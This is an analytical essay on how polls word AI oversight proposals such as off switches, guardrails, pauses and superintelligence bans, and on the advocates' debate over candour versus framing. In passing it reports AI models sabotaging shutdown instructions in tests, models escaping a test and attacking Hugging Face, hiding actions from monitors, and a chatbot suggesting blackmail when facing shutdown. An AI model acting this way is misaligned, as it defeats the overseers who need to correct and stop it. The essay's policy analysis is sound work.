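The alternatives respondents were given probably explain much of the contrast with Fathom. Maryland's respondents could favour or oppose a treaty. Fathom's and Fox News's respondents could choose coordination only by giving up American control or independence, which many of them value for its own sake. Many people in the survey by Sargent and colleagues trusted a multinational body, even though Americans partly see AI as a contest between nations.

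Support for the weapons treaty may also have declined over time. It was 81% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, the largest change among the six proposals that the Program repeated. Support for pre-testing, audits and disclosure changed by no more than 2 points. The comparison is imperfect because the first sample consisted of registered voters and the second of all adults.

Republicans support some AI agreements despite their reluctance to coordinate. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, surveyed 750 Republican voters in the same month as the Fox News poll. It found that 77% supported President Trump negotiating a particular kind of AI agreement with China, while 9% were opposed. Many of these voters presumably trusted Trump to protect American interests but would not trust an international body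 to do so. The same treaty could lose their support under another president.

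## Where popular wording misstates a proposal

A description of an oversight proposal is accurate if it leaves a typical reader with true beliefs about what the proposal would do, to whom, who would enforce it and what it would cost. A description can be inaccurate because it says something false, such as calling voluntary guidelines a law, or because it leaves something out, such as a prison sentence. An ambiguous word can also make it inaccurate, as "guardian" might if some people picture an official and others a machine. Every short description omits something, but an omission matters only if it leaves readers with a false belief about one of these four points.

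Popularity and accuracy conflict only if a more accurate description of the same proposal wins less support. Suppose 80% of one group support a law after reading a one-line description, and 80% of a second, randomly chosen group support it after also reading about its fines and costs. Campaigners could then use the full description without losing support. Details might even increase support, since the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

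### A guaranteed off switch

In a June 2026 survey, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey lists three kinds of control the phrase could cover. Governments could restrict access to the specialised chips that AI systems need, for example through licences. A company could cut off a system's users or disable some of its abilities. Or someone could cut the power or network connection at a data centre. Respondents could therefore agree with the statement while picturing quite different policies.

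The word "guaranteed" is harder to defend. The institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, and that AI models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests. People can want a guarantee that nobody can yet give, so the statement isn't false. But a campaigner who told voters that a particular law would guarantee shutdown would be misleading them.

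Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill of this kind in July, six weeks after the poll. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) at least partly answers all four questions.

| Question | "Off switch" statement | Kill switch bill |
|---|---|---|
| What would it do? | Guarantee an "off switch" | Make companies able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
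| To whom? | "The most powerful AI systems" | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop |
| Who would enforce it? | Not specified | The Department of Homeland Security, with appeals to a federal court |
| What would it cost? | Not specified | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, and possible disruption to critical infrastructure |

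The bill would require companies to have a way to shut down their systems, but it could not guarantee that the method would work. The incidents that would allow the department to order a shutdown include a system sabotaging an earlier shutdown instruction, so the drafters evidently expected that a shutdown might fail. A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Because the bill covers companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it, a company could argue that a powerful model it keeps for its own use is exempt.

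The sponsors' own description of the bill is slightly too broad. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to ordering the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, the department could order a shutdown only after deciding that an incident had occurred, though the incident need not have hurt anyone. For example, it would count as an incident if a system hid its actions from a monitoring mechanism.

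The sponsors also cited the escape of OpenAI's models and their attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that this happened during an internal test, and that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The emergency power therefore appears not to cover the example the sponsors used to justify it. A lawyer might disagree, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

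The sponsors also said that the Commerce Department had used export law to "shut down" two of Anthropic's models, which is closer to false. Tom's Hardware explains that the department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Customers did lose access, but the wording wrongly suggests that the government ordered a shutdown.

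A more modest description of an off switch may be about as popular as a guaranteed one. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 83% agreed that the people operating a powerful AI system must have a way to shut it down quickly, and 3% disagreed. The 3-point difference from the 86% for a guaranteed switch is well within the margin of error, although the polls were four months apart.

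Earlier in the same survey, voters chose between two longer statements. One called for human control, honesty from developers and a "dependable off-switch". The other argued that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems. Voters preferred the first by 77% to 11%. The counterargument may have reduced support for the off switch, but so may the other demands in the first statement.

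No pollster appears to have asked about the kill switch bill itself. A fairly accurate description would need only a few sentences:

> Large AI companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. A shutdown could disrupt services that rely on the system, and it might not work if the system resisted.

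### Guardrails that may or may not bind

"Guardrails" can mean rules that companies must follow or advice that they may ignore. In September 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to publish standards for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that the standards would be voluntary. Supporters could call them guardrails, but the same word could also describe a law with heavy fines.

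One bill can contain both compulsory and advisory measures. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) uses "guardrails" for parts of a Massachusetts bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks and would establish a commission to consider AI safety and regulation. The frameworks would be compulsory, but the commission might only make recommendations. GBH also reports that three-quarters of the state's voters favoured regulations creating a commission to "help regulate AI companies". If the pollster described the commission that way, some voters probably thought it would be a regulator.

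Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Someone who promises "guardrails" without saying whether they would be required or voluntary could win support from people who would reject the actual policy.

The AI Policy Institute's poll questions stated that companies "would be mandated" to adopt safety measures, so the 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation were endorsing binding rules. The question didn't specify who would enforce the rules or what they would cost. The institute's news release, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, describes the guardrails as "mandatory" in the text but not in the headline. A politician who had read only the headline could cite the poll in support of voluntary guidelines.

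A poll for Demand Progress asked about two different proposals, and people could easily mistake the second for a more accurate wording of the first. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (Demand Progress, 2025) reports that 79% of 1,700 registered voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress". The mention of slower progress may have lowered support, but so may the mention of government. The first proposal also doesn't specify what would count as proof or who would judge it, so we don't know how much support it would have had with those details and a stated drawback.

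### A pause by whom, and until when

"Pause" is even less specific, because it leaves out who would stop, what they would stop doing, for how long, and how anyone would check. The 2023 open letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not pause voluntarily.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. A pause on those terms would need some way to check compliance abroad, and might never begin.

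The bill that Sanders's office was announcing, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would instead stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Companies could presumably keep developing AI in their existing data centres.

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. Data for Progress soon polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the plan, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

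That account of the poll omits some of the bill's strongest provisions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The "temporary" pause has no end date. It would last until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing AI models, which could take years if Congress was slow to fund it.

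The ban may also cover more than voters expect. Common Dreams says it targets programs that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. But the definition in the summary doesn't mention resisting shutdown, and a system need only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some systems already on sale meet that definition.

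The published figures don't show whether these details would reduce support. Prison terms might put some voters off and convince others that the government was serious. Support for less permanent bans was similar. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% supported a ban "for the time being" when the alternative was no regulation. Perhaps many people judge the general idea of a ban and pay little attention to how long it would last, but the polls differ too much to be sure.

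### An advertisement about job losses

The sharpest public dispute over wording concerns a claim about AI rather than about a law. In March 2026, David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, finished surveys and message tests on AI and the cost of living. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* includes an example video script that begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It gives no source for the figure.

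ITIF, a technology policy think tank, replies in *Polling as Propaganda* that the claim has "no credible empirical basis" and that estimates from mainstream research are nowhere near it. It accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation".

ITIF takes a side in this debate, arguing that technology which raises productivity improves living standards even though it eliminates some jobs. It calls the study "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda". Americans for Responsible Innovation expects more disruption than most economists do. Its report, summarised in MacKenzie's *Economists Underestimate AI's Workforce Disruption*, argues that AI could also take over many of the new jobs that economists expect it to create. That is a reason to doubt low estimates, but it doesn't support a figure of 75% within five years.

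ITIF is right about the main point, even though nobody can yet prove a five-year forecast false. "Is projected to" means that someone has made a forecast, and Blue Rose identifies none. An advertisement could have attributed a forecast to a named economist or warned that AI "could" eliminate many jobs.

The script also leaves out costs. It promises a guaranteed job, income protection of up to $250,000, and health care without premiums. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay "their fair share", but the script gives no total cost or tax rate.

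But ITIF overstates what the firm measured. Blue Rose compared the effects of more than 1,000 videos on support for Democrats and concluded that populist messages about AI worked better than messages on other topics. It did not isolate the effect of the 75% claim or report whether the videos raised support for any AI policy. To find out whether the exaggeration helped Democrats, Blue Rose would have to compare the video with an otherwise identical version that used a defensible forecast.

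ITIF's article also misleads by omission. It quotes a survey question that offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The quotation leaves out the reason given for the incentives, which was that America would outcompete the rest of the world. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* included that reason, even though it is critical of the industry. Respondents favoured helping workers by 58% to 20%, but the full question they answered was less one-sided than ITIF's version.

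ITIF also complains that Blue Rose "buries" the finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF doesn't mention. When people could answer "not sure" to a question about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

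The two organisations also disagree about whether Americans connect AI with a rigged economy. ITIF alleges that Blue Rose primed respondents with phrases about a rigged system and then treated the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But the phrases ITIF quotes are from Blue Rose's summary of its findings, and nothing in the presentation indicates that respondents saw them before answering. The 64% had chosen "rigged for the elite" over "mostly fair for everyone" in a question that didn't mention AI, so ITIF has good reason to doubt Blue Rose's conclusion that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". Blue Rose does not appear to have published a reply.

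### Two renamed institutes

Governments also choose names that affect how people understand oversight. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The British change was partly substantive. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team there to study criminal uses of AI. But the institute had tested advanced models from the beginning for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and it continued to do so. "Security" describes that work reasonably well, though some people may not realise that it includes research on keeping AI under human control.

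The American name is less informative. The Commerce Department presented the change as a move away from regulation and gave the centre a new task of opposing foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies. But the centre kept testing models for national security risks. In a June 2026 survey question, the AI Policy Institute explained that CAISI evaluates American and foreign systems, focusing on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and had recently reached agreements with several companies to test their most advanced models. Someone who knew only the name would probably not guess most of this. The word "Standards" might also suggest binding rules, but the tests depended on agreements with the companies.

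After reading that description and an argument from each side, 64% supported a law to make CAISI permanent and 17% opposed it. The chart in the institute's report labels CAISI "the federal AI testing office", which is clearer than its official name. No pollster appears to have compared support for the office under its old and new names.

### Which fuller descriptions pollsters have tested

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either a popular wording from the table below or a fuller account of the same proposal. The figures in the last column come from separate questions, some about slightly different proposals, so a gap between the last two columns doesn't measure how much support a proposal loses when it is described accurately.

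| Wording | What it leaves out | Measured support | Closest test of a fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed off switch" | The mechanism, who could use it, and whether it would work | 86% (AI Policy Institute) | 77% with other demands and a counterargument (Future of Life Institute); kill switch bill **untested** |
| "Regulatory guardrails", defined as mandatory | Who enforces them, and the cost | 78% against no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 71% for a law requiring safety tests, with an objection (AI Policy Institute) |
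| "Six-month pause" | Who enforces it, and how | 57% in 2023 (YouGov) | **Untested** |
| Temporary pause and permanent superintelligence ban | Prison terms, the breadth of the ban, and the lack of an end date | 68% (Common Dreams) | **Untested** |
| "Prove their systems are safe" | What counts as proof, who judges it, and the cost | 79% (Demand Progress) | **Untested** |
| "Single national policy" | Whether it blocks state laws | 71% (TechNet) | 34% for a national standard that states could not exceed, against 53% for a federal minimum (Demand Progress) |
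| "AI guardian" | Its powers, and whether it is a person or a machine | **Untested** | **Untested** |
| "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" | That it tests AI systems for dangers | **Untested** by name alone | 64% with its duties and an objection (AI Policy Institute) |

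## The argument over candour and persuasion

An advocate can describe an oversight proposal accurately and still hide why they want it. For example, someone who fears that AI will kill everyone might campaign for safety tests by talking only about fraud and lost jobs. People who worry about AI disagree over whether this is sensible politics, cowardice or a kind of lying. Climate scientists had much the same argument decades earlier.

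### The case for plain speaking

Nate Soares argued for candour in MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought about AI. The boldest thing any of them said was that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity.

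In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that replacing one's main concern with a more "palatable" one is a serious mistake. He said the substitute is often no more palatable and uses up time with people who could act. It can also confuse listeners, make enemies of people who share the main concern, and arouse suspicion. He doesn't ask everyone to predict extinction. He considers a warning about AI-assisted bioweapons cowardly only if the speaker thinks superintelligence is the more pressing danger, so a biosecurity expert who feared bioweapons most could give the same warning candidly.

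Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which would also have required companies to be able to shut down their models. He had advised the drafters to mention extinction explicitly and propose stronger rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly milder one might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had criticised AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a benefit to established companies, and inferred that politicians had not understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He thinks its modest demands made the danger harder to believe in, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual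 reports.

One critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares was unsure whether a bolder bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this memory could be hindsight. The two disagree partly about what a bill is for, since the critic was asking whether it would become law and Soares also cared about what the public would learn from it.

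Later events support the critic's view that modest bills can pass. In 2025, California enacted a milder law that requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws, and Illinois also required annual independent audits. Soares could answer that none of these laws stops a company from building superintelligence.

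Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who gives only the name Gabe make a harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They count hiding one's beliefs as lying, whatever the motive, when it will predictably mislead others. They were criticising people who privately wanted to halt progress towards human-level AI but publicly praised "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stricter safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe say that because so many people kept quiet, others told them hardly anyone in AI safety wanted to stop. This silence made the view sound extreme, which gave people more reason to hide it.

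In the most popular reply, a commenter called Daniel objected to the word "lying". He argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and that this is dishonest only if they misstate their preference elsewhere. That is a good defence of advocates who would admit what they want if asked, but it doesn't cover someone who tells a senator that a pause would be foolish while privately hoping for one.

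*On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, defines a lie as "anti-information", which predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition includes accidental lies, and the author accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. The definition identifies a real harm but doesn't separate dishonest speakers from careless ones. By this definition, an advocate who says "we might all die" would be lying if most listeners would predictably take this to mean next year.

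Candid statements do not always sound bold, because the honest answer for someone with mixed views may be long and complicated. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post, speaking for people who put the chance of disaster at around 25%, said they couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying how it should stop. The participant compared making such an announcement to the way Iranian leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

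### The case for starting with familiar harms

Other campaigners would begin with harms that people already recognise. One commenter on Soares's post suggested starting with "tangible real issues people can see now", such as lost jobs and deepfakes, after which people might be more willing to discuss extinction. On this view, starting with an accessible topic is no more deceptive than teaching an easy example first.

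A technology founder made a longer case on an AI forum in 2026, comparing two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London that February. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The founder also argued that a campaign about a narrow harm can lead to a broad law. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and the campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than such material.

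Neither example is conclusive. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London, and people often oppose a building near their homes without caring about the wider issue. The Online Safety Act grew to cover other harms on the same kinds of platforms, but someone who joins a campaign over a data centre's water use might have no interest in keeping AI under human control.

An organiser at PauseAI tried this approach and gave it up. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction argument eventually, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But campaigns on copyright attracted little attention, and sharing PauseAI's material with a Facebook group of 80,000 opponents of AI art had no effect. The organiser now wants extinction "front-and-centre" even at protests about something else, such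 as a company's broken safety commitments. This was one small organisation's experience, and the organiser doesn't know why the earlier approach failed.

Some people can leave extinction out of their arguments without hiding their views, because they doubt that AI will cause it. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that AI safety groups were paying online creators to make videos. One was Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction. Green said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He could make a video about AI's other problems without concealing a fear of extinction, but ControlAI would be concealing its main fear if it never mentioned the subject.

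Speakers can also be both candid and accessible. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said at a Berkeley event covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher and tells them, "I think we might all die." He adapts his vocabulary but not his subject to his audience, leaving out terms such as "recursive self-improvement".

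### An older argument among scientists

In a 1989 interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists face a "double ethical bind". As scientists they must include every doubt and caveat, but as people who want to prevent a disaster they need media coverage, so they "have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". He said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

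Critics have often quoted this as advice to exaggerate. In 1996 Julian Simon, who argued that environmental trends were improving, falsely attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied that critics almost always left out his last line. He had been complaining about a style of journalism that leaves no time for caveats. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, along with longer writing where interested people could find the details. He also wanted scientists to make clear that the odds of a disaster are a scientific question, while what to do about it is a choice about values.

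The full quotation shows that Schneider did not recommend exaggeration. But his remedies only partly solve the problem, because most people who hear a frightening scenario on television will never read the scientist's book.

Matthew Nisbet and Chris Mooney went further in an essay for the journal *Science*, reproduced in MindBlog's *Framing science* (2007). They argued that explaining the facts better would not end controversies, because people filter news through their political and religious beliefs. They cited a Pew survey in which 75% of Democrats but only 23% of college-educated Republicans attributed global warming to human activity. They wanted scientists to connect their subjects with values their audiences already held, "without misrepresenting scientific information". For example, scientists could present climate change as a matter of religious duty and evolution as a foundation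 for medical progress. They wrote that in many cases scientists should "strategically avoid emphasizing the technical details".

A scientist who answered them line by line in *Science Policy Forum* (2007) called it unethical to hide a legitimate scientific controversy for political gain. They had also suggested stressing the economic harm that fights over evolution do to communities, which the scientist rejected because nobody should accept evolution just because it makes America richer. That objection is partly unfair, since the economic argument is about whether a town should keep evolution in its schools, not whether evolution is true. But the objection does apply to AI campaigns, because an argument about lost jobs may justify retraining workers without being a good reason to test models for dangerous behaviour.

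Earle Holland, who handled research communications at Ohio State University, accused Nisbet and Mooney of dishonesty. In their reply, published by Big Think, they pointed out that scientists already choose what to emphasise when they write grant proposals, journal articles and expert testimony. They cited the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had reached religious readers by presenting conservation as a moral duty as well as a scientific matter. In a talk covered by CJR's *Just the Facts, and Opinions Too* (2007), Mooney distinguished framing from spin, and Nisbet accepted that people could misuse framing. In *Part III* of a later defence, Mooney conceded that both of them had made errors but still thought framing was important for science communication.

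### Emphasis, omission and deception

The fact that every message has some frame doesn't make every choice of frame acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers a surgeon who can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The surgeon has to mention one of them first, so some philosophers see nothing manipulative in choosing deliberately. The entry replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

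Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, which covers unnoticed framing effects but not obvious tactics such as guilt trips and nagging. The encyclopedia's examples of manipulative tactics also include exaggeration and heightening someone's fear to change their mind, so candid advocates can manipulate people too. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI takeovers, says such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He may sincerely believe in the danger and still frighten people more than the evidence justifies.

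The most useful test for advocates comes from Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. He imagines Anna, who supports abortion rights and is trying to persuade Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which occurs when:

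- the speaker is trying to persuade someone of a conclusion;
- the speaker sincerely believes the conclusion;
- the speaker knows a true fact that the listener might count against it;
- the speaker deliberately withholds the fact for that reason;
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey thinks that rational manipulation usually wrongs the listener, who would want to judge all the relevant evidence and hasn't agreed to do without it. Stressing one's best points doesn't count as rational manipulation, and neither does omitting something for lack of time, though that excuse is weaker in a long or repeated conversation. Mentioning a fact only in the fine print in order to hide it does count. By this test, Schneider would be excused for leaving caveats out of a short interview because they are in his books, unless he had put them in the books so that few people would see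 them.

Suppose an advocate of safety tests hides a fear of extinction because a senator might take it as a sign that the tests are a first step towards a ban. This omission meets Breakey's first four conditions, but whether it meets the fifth depends on the setting. Viewers expect a campaign advertisement to be one-sided, so the omission could be acceptable there. It could be manipulative when a senator privately asks an expert what worries them most, because the senator expects a full answer.

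The test applies equally to advocates of candour. Soares suggests answering dismissive people by pointing to the Nobel laureates and leading researchers who see a real danger. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. An advocate who cites the laureates and deliberately leaves out that disagreement is withholding something the listener would want to know.

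People in this debate often conflate three different acts: choosing which true thing to say first, leaving out something the listener would want to know, and creating a false belief.

| Position | Choosing what to say first | Leaving out something relevant | Creating a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | A mistake if a lesser worry displaces the main one | Cowardly and often harmful | Opposes any pretence |
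| Leahy and Gabe | Wrong if it misdirects people | Lying, if it predictably misleads | Lying |
| Incrementalists | Defend it | Often accept it, at least at first | Reject outright lies |
| Schneider | Accepts it | Accepts it when time is short, if a fuller account is available | Rejects it |
| Nisbet and Mooney | Recommend it | Would play down technical details, but are unclear about doubts | Reject it |
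| Breakey | Permits it | Usually wrong if deliberate and unexpected | Says that even advocates should not lie |

Nobody in the table defends creating false beliefs, and most of the dispute is about omission. Leahy and Gabe treat misleading omissions as lies, while people who defend an omission tend to call it a choice of emphasis.

A single headline can involve all three acts. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown suggested it might turn to blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. He had chosen the more alarming of two true details. If the title didn't make clear that this was an experiment, it left out something important, and some people who never watched the video may now believe that a chatbot tried to kill someone.

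Being candid about motives is also different from being accurate about a proposal. An advocate could admit to fearing extinction and still call for a "pause" without saying who would enforce it. Another with the same fear could talk only about jobs but describe a bill's powers and costs in full.

### Whether candour costs support

Soares's main evidence that candour works is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at the time of Soares's post none would endorse it publicly, which suggests that they still expected candour to hurt them. Soares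 acknowledges that his evidence is partly filtered, and he was asking readers to help promote the book.

With a staff of three, ControlAI used arguments about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. This shows that blunt warnings can persuade politicians, although arguments about jobs or children might have persuaded more of them.

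A preregistered British experiment from March 2026 supports the incrementalists. The Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people may find it easier to be angry about a local data centre than about a future superintelligence.

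This is a good reason not to open a petition drive with extinction, but it doesn't show that advocates should hide their fear of it. A campaign could start with electricity bills and mention extinction on the next page. Willingness to act also differs from support for a rule. In Engagious's focus groups, people backed specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a candid advocate might lose little support for those measures, even among people who don't share the fear.

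The two sides also tend to have different audiences in mind. Soares's stories are mostly about private meetings with officials, who have time to ask questions and can matter a great deal if persuaded. The incrementalists want thousands of people to sign, vote or turn up. Candour could work better in private meetings, while petitions could do better by focusing on familiar harms.

### Whether softening costs trust

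Soares thinks people can tell when an advocate is holding something back, and that it "smells fishy". Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) similarly argues that trust in public institutions erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good". Neither offers data on how much trust is lost.

Some philosophers doubt that openness always builds trust. John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, because people expect science to be infallible. Its author finds this troubling and wants better education about how science works rather than more lying.

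Kelsall rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. In another reply, Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would not tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore takes this as a reminder that experts often distrust the public, as well as the other way round. Advocates who assume that voters can't cope with talk of extinction may be making the same mistake.

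Experiments on other subjects suggest that candour can lower support while raising trust. In a 2021 paper, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported giving more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague or transparent information about a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust. This counts against the claim that openness about bad news always reduces trust, although a health authority has a different relationship with the public from a campaign group.

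Advocates who admit what they want may also lose less credibility than they fear. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist's credibility held up when he called for action on climate change, and fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. A call to ban superintelligence may be closer to the nuclear recommendation than to a general call for action.

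Neither experiment tested how people react when they later discover that someone softened a message. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same advocate's case for safety tests, based on fraud and job losses. In one group, the advocate would also say at the start that their main fear is extinction. A second group would learn this afterwards from an opponent, and a third would never learn it. Everyone would then say how much they trusted the advocate and whether they supported the safety tests.

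If support is highest in the group that never learns of the fear, softening pays, in terms of support alone, only when:

share of the audience who find out < support lost by being candid ÷ support lost by being found out

Suppose that candour lowers support by 4 points, and that softening the message lowers it by 12 points among people who find out. Softening would then be the better choice only if fewer than one person in three found out. Many advocates have already written publicly about extinction, and political groups funded by the AI industry, which call them "doomers", have strong reason to publicise those writings. In a hard-fought campaign, more than a third of people could easily find out.

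Leahy and Gabe would reject this way of deciding. They say people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chances of doom.
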